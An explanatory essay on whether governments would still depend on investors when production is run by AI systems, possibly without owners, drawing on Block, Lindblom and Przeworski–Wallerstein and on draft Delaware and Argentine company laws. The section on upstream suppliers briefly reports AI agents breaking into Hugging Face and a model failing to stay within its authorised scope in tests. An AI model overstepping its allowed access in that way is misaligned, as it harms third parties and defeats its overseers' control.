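# Whether governments are constrained by AI-run production that has no investing owner

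## How governments come to depend on private investors

In political economy, a government is structurally dependent when it needs economic output that depends on other people's decisions, and so tends to favour those people. In a market economy, the most important of these decisions are about investment, such as whether to build a plant, lend to a business or take on staff. Private owners invest for profit, so a government that wants jobs and tax revenue has reason to keep investment profitable. Since the 1970s, scholars have used this idea to explain why reforming governments so often moderate their plans once in office.

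The idea that governments depend structurally on private investors assumes that people fund production and withhold their money when they expect poor returns. AI systems could change this. In an AI-run firm, an AI system makes the daily decisions, whether or not the firm has human owners. In an ownerless firm, nobody has a claim to the profits. A firm could be both, and it would then have no owner deciding whether to invest. The open question is whether a government that needed the output of such firms would have to be as cautious as governments are with investors today. The classic writers on structural dependence had human owners in mind, so applying their work to AI-run firms is an inference that has to start from their original argument.

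That argument has four links:

1. Officials need economic activity, because it brings in revenue and keeps up public support.
2. Private decisions, above all decisions to invest, set the level of that activity.
3. Those decisions respond to expected returns.
4. Officials foresee the response and adjust their policies to avoid it.

When a policy lowers expected or actual returns and investment or output falls as a result, the fall is a return response.

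### How investors come to hold a veto

The American sociologist Fred Block developed the argument in a 1977 essay, which Jacobin reprinted in 2020 as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, with an epilogue by Block. Many of his fellow Marxists held that capitalists control the state directly, by lobbying, paying for campaigns and taking government posts, a view its critics called instrumentalism. The critics answered that the state has some autonomy and can act against particular capitalists for the good of capitalism in general. Block thought this answer led back to instrumentalism. To correct a state that abuses its autonomy, capitalists would have to understand what capitalism needs and act together on that understanding, which would mean they run the state after all.

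He started instead from a division of labour between capitalists and the people who run the government, whom he called "state managers". Capitalists accumulate capital and know their own business interests, but they generally do not know what it takes to keep the social order going. State managers have to think about that order because their own power depends on it. He then had to explain why the state tends to serve capitalists when neither group sets out to make it do so.

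Block argues that state managers of any ideology depend on a reasonable level of economic activity. A government finances itself by taxing and borrowing, and both become harder when the economy shrinks. Voters also turn against a government when there is unemployment and shortages, so a slump may cost officials their jobs, and even a milder one weakens their ability to act. Private investment decisions largely determine how much activity there is, so investors collectively hold a veto over government policy, which takes effect if they invest too little.

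The same dependence gives officials a reason to actively help investors. Block expects state agencies to shape their programmes to encourage investment, for instance by running welfare so that certain industries have a supply of cheap labour. Officials can take a broader view than any single capitalist, who looks after only one firm's profits.

The word "veto" suggests a group of people casting a vote, and Block saw that it might bring back the coordinated ruling class he wanted to do without. He avoids this by appealing to business confidence. An individual capitalist looks at concrete things such as the price of labour and the size of the market, but also judges the general climate, including whether society is stable, whether taxes will rise and whether government agencies will interfere. Business confidence is the sum of these judgements across a national economy, and when it drops, investment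 drops too. Multinational companies, international bankers and currency speculators make similar judgements from abroad. Everyone involved can be thinking only about their own money. Block considers business confidence rather crude, because it can recover after a brutal restoration of order and can fall in response to a reform that would have served capitalists well in the long run.

He illustrates the mechanism with a scenario drawn from several twentieth-century cases, including Chile under Salvador Allende. A left-of-centre government wins an election. Before it has changed any law, confidence falls and speculators sell the currency because they expect inflation. Their expectation is reasonable, since reforms that move income from profits to workers lead firms to raise prices. This is an anticipation effect, a return response that comes after people begin to expect a policy but before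 it takes effect.

The new government can now reassure business or press on with its programme. If it presses on, inflation worsens the trade balance, capital leaves the country, foreign lenders hold back, and a currency crisis follows. To protect its programme, the government imposes controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. These controls threaten individual owners directly, since a firm may no longer be able to set its own prices, buy parts abroad or move its assets to safety. Investment falls sharply, and unemployment and shortages reduce the government's support. It could still take over private firms and put people back to work, but it promised its voters a gradual transition and has not prepared them for a sudden one. So it gives way, loses office, or falls to a military coup.

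Block grants that real episodes of this kind usually come with a hostile press and some conspiring, but he calls conspiracies "basically superfluous" because owners following their own narrow calculations would bring about the same result. A composite scenario makes this plausible but does not prove it, because where conspiracy and disinvestment occurred together, it is hard to tell what disinvestment would have done alone. Block also regards lobbying and campaign money as secondary, though they matter and make officials more receptive.

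Block's epilogue gives examples of officials acting before anything has gone wrong. Newly elected leaders of the left, he writes, ordinarily have to signal to financial markets that they will respect business confidence, usually by appointing people with conventional financial experience. Even Nelson Mandela had to reassure business that he would not pursue the radical reforms his party had long promised. Block acknowledged, however, that the business veto loses much of its force in wartime, deep depressions and postwar reconstruction.

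### Pressure that nobody intends, and pressure that somebody does

Charles Lindblom, a Yale political scientist who was not a Marxist, came to much the same conclusion. He had helped to found pluralism, the theory that policy in a democracy emerges from bargaining among many competing interest groups. By 1977 he had decided that business did not fit this theory. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland recounts Lindblom's argument that companies make decisions about jobs, prices and growth to which no government can be indifferent, which gives them bargaining power that other interest groups lack.

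Lindblom developed this point in his 1982 article "The Market as Prison". Farrelly (2007), a political theorist, explains it in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* by asking why no government doubles the minimum wage overnight. Many voters might like the idea, but employers would cut jobs and move capital abroad, and the harm would outweigh the hoped-for benefit. Many market reforms automatically bring this kind of punishment, in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. "Punishment" here describes the effect on the government, since an employer who lays off staff because wages have doubled wants to protect the firm's margins and may have no opinion of the government. Lindblom traced this to markets' reliance on inducement. A government that wants people to invest, hire or lower their prices has to make it worth their while.

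Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg is an example of inducement. The eastern German state has about 2.5 million inhabitants, and the factory was initially to employ 12,000 people. Blokland describes what the project required: new zoning plans, the clearing of a 300-hectare forest, access roads, moving a railway station two kilometres, and a large supply of water in the driest region of Germany. Other German states would have been glad to have the plant. Even so, Tesla did not get everything it wanted. Its permits stayed provisional while environmental tests and appeals continued, and the factory, which was to start production in July 2021, opened in March 2022. Dependence gave officials a strong reason to help, but local residents and environmental rules still had some influence.

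In all these cases an owner decides whether to invest based on what a project is likely to earn, and demands nothing from the government. *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy* (Young, Banerjee and Schwartz, 2018) uses the term "capital strike" for conscious disinvestment combined with demands for policy changes. Jacobin's *When Capitalists Go on Strike* (2017) gives two examples. A manufacturer refused to invest in the United States until the government cut taxes and loosened regulation, and a technology company's chief executive declared that $181 billion held overseas would not return "until there's a fair rate".

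Young and colleagues argue that even when market forces cause most of the initial disinvestment, as in the crash of 2008, businesses can later use it as a bargaining chip by offering to reinvest in return for concessions. Once officials have been through this, a threat to disinvest, or even a remark about weak business confidence, may be enough to win concessions. The three scholars use this to explain why the Obama administration's 2010 financial reform omitted or weakened limits on bank size and higher capital requirements, despite intense public anger at the banks. Bank lobbying might explain the same result, and a case study of one administration cannot cleanly separate the two influences, although the scholars contend that others in their field have overstated the importance of lobbying and donations.

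Political scientists still disagree about whether automatic pressure on governments matters more than pressure that firms apply deliberately. *Structural Power without the Structure* (Kalaitzake 2022) contrasts an older school, including Block and Lindblom, which treats the pressure as automatic, with newer writers who study how particular firms use it. Cornelia Woll, one of the newer writers, compares a banking crisis to a game of chicken. If banks can convince a government that they are too disorganised to rescue one another, the government has to give in first and pay for the rescue. Kalaitzake thinks the two schools explain different things: automatic pressure sets the limits of policy, while strategy and bargaining help determine which policy is chosen within them.

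A capital strike requires someone who wants a policy changed and can bargain over it. Ordinary disinvestment requires only a decision-maker that reacts to returns, and an AI running a firm could conceivably do that without any political aims.

### How strong the pressure is

Duane Swank tested part of the argument statistically in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* (1992), using yearly data on 16 affluent democracies from 1965 to 1984. He found that governments reduced the corporate tax burden when business investment was low, and reduced it more during economic crises. In hard times, low investment also led to cuts in personal income tax. But Swank judged the response "relatively small", and his analysis of the political context suggested that governments have choices. He thought some may ease corporate taxes as one part of a policy mix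 that also looks after their core supporters.

The association Swank found supports a modest version of the theory. It covers only how governments react once investment is low, and it does not settle whether a tax rise would have lowered investment in the first place.

If officials look ahead, a study of how taxes follow investment can miss the pressure on them. Suppose a finance minister drops a tax rise for fear of its effect on investment. Investment and taxes then stay where they were, and the study finds no effect even though the pressure worked. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, make the related point that researchers who study who won the fight over a bill may miss why only certain bills were ever discussed. Swank's small effect could therefore understate the constraint. It could also be small because the constraint is weak, and defenders of the theory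 cannot attribute every disappointing result to unseen anticipation.

Hacker and Pierson think the pressure that private investors put on governments varies, which would remove some of the disappointment. They agree with Block and Lindblom that it arises "automatically and apolitically" out of decisions in thousands of enterprises. But its strength depends on how far policymakers believe the threat of disinvestment, and they have less reason to believe it when a firm's assets are hard to move. Governments get no warning when a policy doesn't affect profits, and a mixed warning when it hurts some firms and helps others. Nor can they tell from a fall in investment, however alarming, which policy would bring investors back.

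The early American welfare state is their main evidence. Before the Great Depression, social policy was largely left to the states, and state leaders feared that firms would leave for a neighbouring state with lower costs. That fear limited reform even when business did not lobby against it. The Depression moved policymaking to the federal government. Leaving the country is much harder than leaving a state, so employers lost much of their structural influence and had to rely on direct lobbying in a hostile climate, and Congress passed the Social Security Act. The Depression changed much else too, so the effect of mobility is hard to isolate, but the episode fits the idea that owners have more influence when they can move elsewhere. It also helps address a criticism in Culpepper (2015), *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, that the older work struggled to explain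 why business so often loses.

### What an investing owner does

An investing owner is a person or body that supplies a firm's money, claims its profits and can move the money elsewhere. Most writers on structural dependence treat these roles as one, because in a capitalist economy the same party usually has all three. For AI-run firms, it helps to consider each role separately.

The most visible thing private investors do is supply money. Somebody has to pay for buildings and machines before there is anything to sell, and the owner then has a claim on the output. In *The Power of Capital*, a teaching text in radical economics, Reuss (2020) explains that when owners hire workers, they pay the wages, take the entire output as their property and keep the profit from selling it. Somebody then has to decide whether to reinvest the profit in the firm or take it out. The owner can also move money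 to another firm, industry or country.

The best use an owner or firm has for its money if it does not make a given investment is its outside option. A small calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose a factory would earn 8 per cent a year before tax, and the owner could get 5 per cent abroad after tax. With a profits tax of 25 per cent the factory still yields 6 per cent, and the owner builds it. With a tax of 50 per cent it yields 4 per cent, and the money goes abroad. In symbols, the owner builds as long as

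(1 − *t*) × *r* ≥ *r*₀

where *r* is the return before tax, *t* the tax rate and *r*₀ the return on the outside option. In the example the tipping point is a tax of 37.5 per cent. Now take the outside option away. If the owner can neither send the money anywhere else nor take it out and spend it, *r*₀ is zero, and any tax below 100 per cent still leaves a reason to build. Farrelly makes a similar observation about the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice assumes a closed society. Industry in such a society cannot threaten to leave, so the inducements it needs are much smaller than the ones real governments have to offer.

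Owners of large companies leave most decisions to managers, who have considerable freedom. In Blokland's account, Lindblom pointed out that the market does not determine whether managers maximise profit or turnover, whether they do so over the short or long term, or which technology and location they choose. An AI system that took over the running of a company would first take over this managerial work. The company could still have shareholders, who could claim its profits and sell their shares.

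Most of the argument holds without an owner. Officials want revenue and public support whoever owns the factories. Private decisions set the level of activity as long as somebody or something outside the government makes them. Officials will trim their policies if they expect a bad response, largely regardless of who or what produces it. The owner matters in the remaining step, where investment decisions respond to returns. Owners want the profit for themselves, so they care about a tax on it, and they have other uses for their money, so they can respond by investing less. Without an owner, something else has to make investment fall when returns fall. If nothing does, officials have no such fall to anticipate, and the government can raise the tax without losing output.

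### Four views of what happens without the owner

AI systems may replace managers and workers while people, companies and funds still supply the money and collect the profits. Production with no investing owner would then be rare, and all four links would hold much as Block described them. Owners might even react to a new tax faster than before.

Others would look at the firm's objective. An AI system whose objective is profit could turn down the factory in the example above at a tax of 50 per cent, even though no human being would gain or lose by its choice. A system whose objective is to supply a fixed amount of electricity might ignore the tax as long as it could pay its bills. An owner is therefore one of several things that can make decisions sensitive to returns. Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein's formal model of 1988 helps identify which features of the decision-maker the theory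 needs.

Output can also fall without anyone deciding to withhold it. A firm that pays so much tax that it cannot replace worn-out machines will produce less next year, regardless of its objective or who, if anyone, owns it. Because this decline comes from actual returns, it would not start on election night and would tend to arrive later than the flight of nervous investors in Block's scenario.

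The remaining view is that dependence on AI would be a different kind of constraint. A producer is indispensable if much would be lost were it to stop, however likely or unlikely a policy is to make it stop. Structural dependence in Block's sense also requires that an unwelcome policy make stopping more likely. Writing on business power sometimes conflates the two. YES! Magazine's *The Secret to Corporate Power*, for example, lists investment capital alongside food, transportation and medicine among the resources that give corporations their power over society. A government that relied on AI systems for its food supply would lose an enormous amount if they stopped. But if the systems would keep producing under any tax the government chose, it would have reason to guard them, keep spares and worry about who can switch them off, and no reason to keep the tax low.

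## The view that AI-run firms will still have owners who can withhold money

An AI system can do every job in a firm without supplying the firm's money. As long as people or their companies pay for the firm's computing power, licences and stock, they decide whether to invest. They can turn down a project with a poor return after tax, whether a human manager or an AI system would run it.

Automation could even make owners quicker to leave. A firm without employees owes no redundancy pay and has no workforce campaigning to keep it open. If it also rents its computers, it has little equipment to sell at a loss. These are predictions from the older theory, not observations of AI-run firms. The legal forms that governments are now drafting for such firms provide more concrete evidence, because the drafters have to decide who puts in the money, who gets the profits and who can close the firm down.

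### Delaware's single member

More than two million companies have their legal home in the US state of Delaware, according to the news outlet Spotlight Delaware. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create a type of company called the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the AIC and conduct its business. The owner, whom the draft calls the "member", would be entitled to the AIC's profits, would bear its losses and could change the agent's abilities and training.

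Every AIC must have exactly one member, which cannot be another AIC. All AICs would operate in a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which officials exempt selected firms from certain rules for a limited time. Only an organisation formed under Delaware law can apply, so the member would typically be a company with its own shareholders.

The member must put in enough cash at the start to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". Among other things, the AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its line of business. Its assets must exceed its debts by a minimum amount that Delaware's Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to cash. If losses reduce this cushion, the member must pay in more, and the AIC's creditors can enforce this duty.

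In return, the law shields the member from the AIC's debts, except in cases of fraud, wilful lawbreaking or business outside the AIC's stated purpose. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, present this link between capital and liability as one of the plan's main protections. Both have a stake in the plan, because John Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

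If the state plans a tax that would lower the AIC's profits, the member can stop adding money beyond the required minimum and take out whatever the AIC holds above that minimum. It can also sell its interest to another eligible owner, but only its entire interest. Or it can dissolve the AIC at any time, pay the debts and keep what is left. During the trial, it would have to follow the exit plan it filed with its application, and finish or hand over any continuing obligations to customers.

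A hypothetical AIC has assets of $10 million, debts of $4 million and a required minimum of $1 million. The member can take out almost $5 million, as long as the money is in cash and the business can manage without it. The member could recover $6 million by dissolving the AIC, if the assets sell for their stated value. If the member sells its interest instead, the money stays in the AIC and production can carry on. The buyer pays less if the business has poorer prospects, and the seller bears that loss.

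The duty to top up keeps money in an AIC that has already made losses, since the member cannot simply walk away from a shortfall. It also gives a member that expects losses a reason to close the AIC while it is still healthy. If a levy on computing power turned a yearly profit of $800,000 into a loss of $200,000, a member that stayed would eventually have to pay to restore the cushion, so the sensible time to leave would be before the levy began. That would be an anticipation effect of the kind Block described, within a single firm.

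How high a tax the member will accept depends on how much it could recover by closing the business. Suppose the earlier factory, which its owner would not build at a tax above 37.5 per cent, costs $100 million. Once built, it earns $8 million a year before tax but would sell for only $50 million, which would earn $2.5 million a year abroad. The owner therefore keeps it running until the tax passes about 69 per cent. An AIC that rents its computing power and holds mostly cash resembles the factory before construction, because its owner can recover nearly everything and will leave at a tax not much above 37.5 per cent. Hacker and Pierson's point about movable assets would apply fully to such a firm.

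Under the draft, Delaware officials could suspend a member from the trial or order its AIC dissolved, for reasons including harm to the state's interests. But a power to stop production is of little use against an owner who is threatening to stop it, and the draft contains no general power to make a member continue.

The state also has a financial motive for pleasing such owners. Spotlight Delaware reports that companies with their legal home there pay more than $2 billion in taxes and fees, about a third of state revenue. At a meeting in June, Patibanda-Sanchez called the prospect of a new company form "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". This dependence is narrower than the one Block had in mind, because a company can register in Delaware and produce everything elsewhere.

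The proposal is not yet law, and State Representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware that the General Assembly would not consider it until 2027. In *Alternative Entities*, a post on a corporate-law blog, Jenkins (2026) also expected legislators to introduce it then, and reported the blogger Ann Lipton's doubt about whether the form would protect owners from liability. Owners who shared that doubt might invest less money, or none. Even if the bill passes, each test could last at most 24 months, so the trial would provide evidence about how the owners of a few temporary firms behave, but little about a whole economy.

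### Argentina's optional humans

President Javier Milei's government in Argentina has promoted a plan that sounds more radical. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) described a bill that would make human shareholders optional and let AI agents own and operate a company with "no shareholders at all". If that were right, such a company would have no investing owner.

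The text of the bill is more conventional. It comes from the country's executive branch and would replace the companies law of 1972. Under article 1 of the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), a company exists when one or more persons commit to contributing to it. Article 10 requires the company's statutes to identify these members and, in general, to record what each has contributed or promised. A member can be another company, so human shareholders are optional in that sense, but every company must have at least one member. Article 14 lets a company of any type count as "automated" if it does business through AI agents or autonomous algorithms and needs no staff for its ordinary operations. It does not exempt automated companies from having members.

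Article 24 allows single-member companies to own other single-member companies, so one automated company could apparently own another, which Delaware's draft forbids. Unless the chain of owners is circular, it ends with a person or organisation that put in money and can decide whether to put in more.

Other provisions weaken the owner's ties to the firm more than automation does. Article 1 lets a company's statutes direct its profits to any purpose, so a member could found a company and give up the income. Under article 14, an automated company is liable with its own assets for harm its AI systems cause. Under article 18, members of most company types owe nothing beyond the contribution they agreed to make, even if the company leaves wages or taxes unpaid, whereas a Delaware member must keep replenishing the cushion. An Argentine owner who expects a harsher tax can therefore wait to see whether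 it comes, and the anticipation effect may be weaker.

The bill also creates a company type modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose rules run as code on a shared digital ledger. The Next Web reports that such a company would need a human legal representative to sign for it, a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. The promoter's liability to outsiders for those early obligations ends once the company is properly registered. The company also has members, who hold their stakes as digital tokens and must identify themselves.

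A representative or a promoter is not an investing owner. A representative who fears prosecution might resign, and the company might then be unable to sign contracts, but a higher tax on its profits gives the representative no reason to resign. Most of the Argentine debate is about who is responsible for damage, while Block's argument depends on who can move the money. A law could require every firm to have a responsible human without creating anyone who would invest or withhold money depending on returns.

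The government sent the bill to Congress on 29 May 2026, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a law firm's summary. The bill's text has changed little since then, but its prospects have worsened. According to Río Negro's *La alerta global por la IA llegó al Congreso*, the bill was with the Senate's General Legislation committee in September, and legislators from several blocs were saying privately that they would not back autonomous companies. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc in the Senate, announced in August that she wanted to require responsible humans in automated companies.

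More than 30 organisations have asked Bullrich to drop both the automated company and the DAO. C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* noted in September that the changes she had promised had not appeared. The bill was still in committee on 27 September, Pessarini reported for the news agency EFE in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would allow automated companies but require human responsibility and the identification of their real owners. A government would then at least know whose money was at stake.

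### How a firm could lose its owner under existing law

US law may already allow what Argentina's bill does not. The law professor Shawn Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes a way to remove the owner from a limited liability company (LLC), a common American form whose owners can arrange its internal government largely as they please. It takes four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
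2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, its private constitution, under which it does whatever an autonomous system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the system's hardware and any intellectual property that it needs.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

Lawyers disagree mainly about the last step. By default, an LLC must dissolve if it goes too long without a member. Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* gives the limit as 90 days under the model statute behind more than twenty states' laws and 180 days in New York, though the operating agreement can set a different period in either case.

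Matt Scherer, Bayern's main critic, objects that some statutes define an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, and that courts would not let an LLC continue without members. Bayern answers that definitions do not override a statute's operative provisions, some of which expressly allow an LLC without members. Virginia, for example, lets people form an LLC before anyone has joined it. Bayern acknowledges that such companies usually sit unused until an owner needs them, and a court might treat one that has traded for years differently. His case rests on his reading of the statutes, not on a ruling about an operating LLC without members.

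Bayern describes two alternatives in case courts insist that LLCs have members. A founder could set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Or a founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to agree before anything changes, and pay 20 of them to vote no every time. Both arrangements satisfy a rule that companies must have members, but nobody could realistically take the money out. Delaware's draft would block the basic version with no members for AICs, because an AIC without a member would have to dissolve regardless of its operating agreement, but it would leave ordinary LLCs as they are.

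The founder of a zero-member LLC supplies its first assets, then gives up the profits and the power to withdraw assets. A later tax on those profits costs the founder nothing, and no owner remains to respond by investing less. The state can still regulate the company, sue it or dissolve it. Bayern also suggests that such a company could pay people as if they were shareholders without giving them a vote. They would lose income when the tax went up but could not make the company invest less.

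Those who expect owners to remain can reply that few people give away a working business. A founder who wants the money back might become a creditor by lending it to the LLC before leaving. Lenders also compare returns, and could refuse a new loan if a tax made repayment doubtful. An ownerless firm would therefore still depend on people who can put their money elsewhere if it were to grow faster than its earnings allow. This reply is weaker for a firm that already earns enough to pay for its own expansion.

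### The investors upstream

Even a firm with no owner buys from firms that have owners. It needs computing power and, unless it has its own model, access to someone else's. The largest suppliers are companies with shareholders. After four of them reported first-quarter results, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put their combined plans 77 per cent above the previous year's $410 billion. Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Fortune, July 2026). Not all of this money goes into AI, and the totals do not show how much spending a given tax would deter. They do show that AI-run production, with or without owners, would depend on very large investments that private companies can choose not to repeat.

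A government has good reason to worry about taxing an ownerless firm's supplier, but much less reason to limit its tax on the firm's own surplus, as long as the firm can pay its bills. Suppose an ownerless firm takes in $100 million a year, pays a supplier $70 million for computing power and model access, and spends $10 million on everything else. A 90 per cent tax on the remaining $20 million leaves the supplier's $70 million untouched. A $10 million levy on the supplier lowers the return on its data centres, and the supplier may build the next one in another country.

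A supplier with few competitors could change this result by raising its price. If it charged the same firm $88 million instead of $70 million, the surplus would shrink to $2 million, and taxing that surplus would raise almost nothing. The profits of ownerless production would then go to the supplier's shareholders. This would happen less often if firms could easily switch to another model or data centre.

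The mechanism is also weaker when computing power comes from abroad. A firm in a small country can rent it from a foreign data centre. The country needs that data centre, but its taxes hardly affect the supplier's worldwide return, so they give the supplier little reason to invest more or less. Investors in computing would put the most pressure on governments that host data centres or hope to.

Suppliers also delay or withhold products for reasons that have little to do with tax. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, Axios, August 2026). Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the month before. In September it halted training again after further incidents with its agents, as reported in *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas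 sin trabajadores*, from Argentina's Ámbito. OpenAI then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

These decisions delayed development work and a new release, which is less severe than cutting off a model that customers already use. Still, a firm whose plans relied on the new model would have had to change them. The motives are not entirely separate from money, since a company that releases a dangerous system can expect lawsuits and lost customers. But a lower profits tax would not have led to an earlier release. When a supplier stops for safety reasons, a government that needs the output can help fix the safety problem or find another supplier, but concessions to investors would not help.

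### Passive and distant owners

The legal forms differ in which of the owner's roles they preserve.

| Form | Who supplies the money | Who claims the profits | Who can take money out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware AIC | One member, with a duty to top up | The member | The member, above the required minimum or by dissolving the AIC |
| Argentine automated company | One or more members, up to an agreed amount | The members, unless the statutes direct profits elsewhere | The members, under the company's rules |
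| LLC with powerless members | The founder at first, then lenders or the firm's own earnings | Whoever the operating agreement names | In practice, nobody |
| Zero-member LLC | The founder at first, then lenders or the firm's own earnings | Nobody, or beneficiaries without a vote | No owner |
| Investor-owned supplier of computing power | Shareholders and lenders | Shareholders | Management, by paying out profits or building less |

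Distance between the firm and its investors probably makes little difference. A Delaware member might be a subsidiary of a subsidiary, with the investors several layers up. Each company in the chain seeks profits from the one below it. A parent that owns twenty AICs can also compare their returns and close the worst, which is harder for a person who owns only one.

Passive owners are harder to predict. An owner who never looks at the accounts will not pull money out ahead of a tax, though a loss large enough to trigger the duty to top up would get their attention. Small shareholders in a big company can sell their shares to someone else, but that takes no money out of the company. A lower share price matters mainly when the company wants to raise new money or its managers' pay depends on the price. An index fund holds a slice of every large company and does not choose between them, so a policy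 that hurts one firm may not lead the fund to sell.

For owners like these, the return response depends on whoever acts for them. In most large companies, managers have long had that role. In an AIC, the software could have it, since Delaware's draft lets either the member or the AI agent decide to pay out money. An agent set to protect the member's return might pay out everything above the legal minimum before the member knew about a new tax, while an agent set to expand the business might leave the money in and keep producing. Bayern's LLC with 1,000 paid strangers would keep investing for as long as its software was set to do so, even if every member objected to the tax.

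## The view that a firm's objective can do the owner's work

The software in Bayern's LLC would keep investing under a higher tax only because its founder had set it up to. Another founder could tell the same software to maximize the company's net worth, and it would then turn down any project that paid less after tax than the alternative.

On this view, investment responds to returns because of the rule a firm follows when it chooses investments, and an owner's wish to get richer is only one source of such a rule. Financial markets already work partly in this way. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) notes that people still make most of the large decisions about investment portfolios, while automated systems make most of the trades. A trading program that sells a country's shares when their expected return drops gains nothing from the sale, though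 it trades with somebody's money and on that person's instructions.

For an ownerless firm to react as an owner would, it has to do better on its objective when after-tax returns rise. It also needs another use for its money that serves the objective better than investing does when returns fall. Any profit objective meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because the firm has no owner who can take the money and spend it.

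### Two taxes on the same project

A project costs 100 and returns 112 a year later, and the firm could earn 5 per cent after tax elsewhere. A 50 per cent tax on the gain of 12 leaves the firm 6, so it invests in the project. A 60 per cent tax leaves it 4.8, so it puts the money elsewhere. The firm's choice changes at a rate of about 58 per cent.

The government could instead keep the rate at 60 per cent but tax all 112 of the receipts, and let the firm deduct the whole cost of the project from the taxable profits of its other business in the year it pays that cost. The deduction saves 60 in tax, so the project costs the firm only 40 of its own money. A year later the firm pays 67.2 in tax and keeps 44.8, a gain of 12 per cent on its 40, which is the same return the project earns with no tax.

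The rate makes no difference, because it shrinks what the firm puts in and what it gets out by the same proportion:

112 × (1 − *t*) ÷ [100 × (1 − *t*)] = 1.12

In effect, the government becomes a silent partner that pays 60 per cent of the cost and collects 60 per cent of the receipts. Economists call this a cash-flow tax. It lets a government take a large share of the proceeds without making a profitable project unprofitable.

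### Przeworski and Wallerstein's model

This kind of tax matters because of theorists' earlier claims about redistribution. *Social Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2025) separates a weak version of structural dependence from a strong one. In the weak version, governments and unions cannot divide national income however they like, because a capitalist economy cannot run for long on zero or negative profits, but many divisions are still possible. In the strong version, the economy has only one equilibrium division between wages and profits, and any attempt to push wages above it sets off an investment strike and a downturn.

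Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a formal model to test the logic behind such claims. In the model, owners divide their income between investment and consumption, and the government decides on taxes and transfers. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that the theory is false "in a static sense", because once suitable taxes and transfers are in place, private investment can continue under virtually any distribution of consumption between owners and wage earners.

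In the example above, an owner with a profit of 100 and no tax to pay can consume 100 now, or invest it and consume 112 next year. Under the cash-flow tax, the choice is between 40 now and 44.8 next year. The owner is much poorer either way, but waiting a year still brings 12 per cent more, so the reason to invest is as strong as before. The government can pass the other 60 to wage earners.

In *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995) later named the taxes that work in this way and applied the argument to money that can leave the country. They found that a government with the right kind of tax can raise a good deal from profits that owners do not reinvest, without changing private investment, even if owners can move their money across borders. An owner who sends the profit abroad has not invested it at home, and so pays the 60 in tax first. The remaining 40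 grows to 42 at 5 per cent, less than the 44.8 from the domestic project.

The result covers taxes and transfers but not wage rises. If higher wages cut the project's return from 112 to 104, the project would earn 4 per cent with or without the cash-flow tax, and the firm would prefer its outside option. Farrelly's example of a doubled minimum wage therefore still holds. Owners' fixed living costs also complicate the result. An owner who needs 30 a year to live on must take 75 out of the firm to have 30 left after a 60 per cent tax, which leaves only 25 to invest.

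The deduction is also worth less to firms that have no other profits to set it against, which includes most new firms. Suppose such a firm must wait to deduct the 100 from next year's receipts. It then pays 60 per cent of 12 and keeps 104.8, the same as under the ordinary tax on gains, so it does not invest, because it could get 105 elsewhere. If the government lets the unused deduction grow at 5 per cent interest, the firm deducts 105, pays tax on only 7, and keeps 107.8, so it invests.

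### Why an announcement can do more harm than the tax

Przeworski and Wallerstein also conclude that governments may still depend on investors "in a dynamic sense". The same policies that do not affect investment once they are in place reduce it while people are anticipating them.

Suppose the government announces the same 60 per cent cash-flow tax this year but starts it next year. A firm that invests now pays the full 100, because there is no tax yet to deduct it from. Next year the project returns 112, of which the tax takes 67.2 and leaves 44.8. If the firm instead puts the 100 into its outside option now, it has 105 next year, so waiting leaves it more than 60 better off. This is a pure anticipation effect, because the project's pre-tax return has not changed and the firm would build it under the same tax a year later.

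A small tax is enough to produce the effect. Where there is no tax this year, an announced rate above 6.25 per cent already makes it worthwhile to wait, although a rate of 60 or even 90 per cent would not deter the firm once in force. More generally, if the rate is *t*₀ this year and *t*₁ next year, the firm invests now only if

1.12 × (1 − *t*₁) ÷ (1 − *t*₀) ≥ 1.05

A rise from 50 to 55 per cent therefore stops the project for a year, but a rise to 53 per cent does not. An expected cut brings investment forward.

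The government doesn't have to announce anything. If a firm that decides by expected return thinks there is a chance *p* that a 60 per cent tax will arrive next year, it expects to keep 112 − 67.2*p*, which falls below 105 once *p* passes about 10 per cent. Block's speculators, who sell the currency on election night before any law has changed, could be responding to odds of this size.

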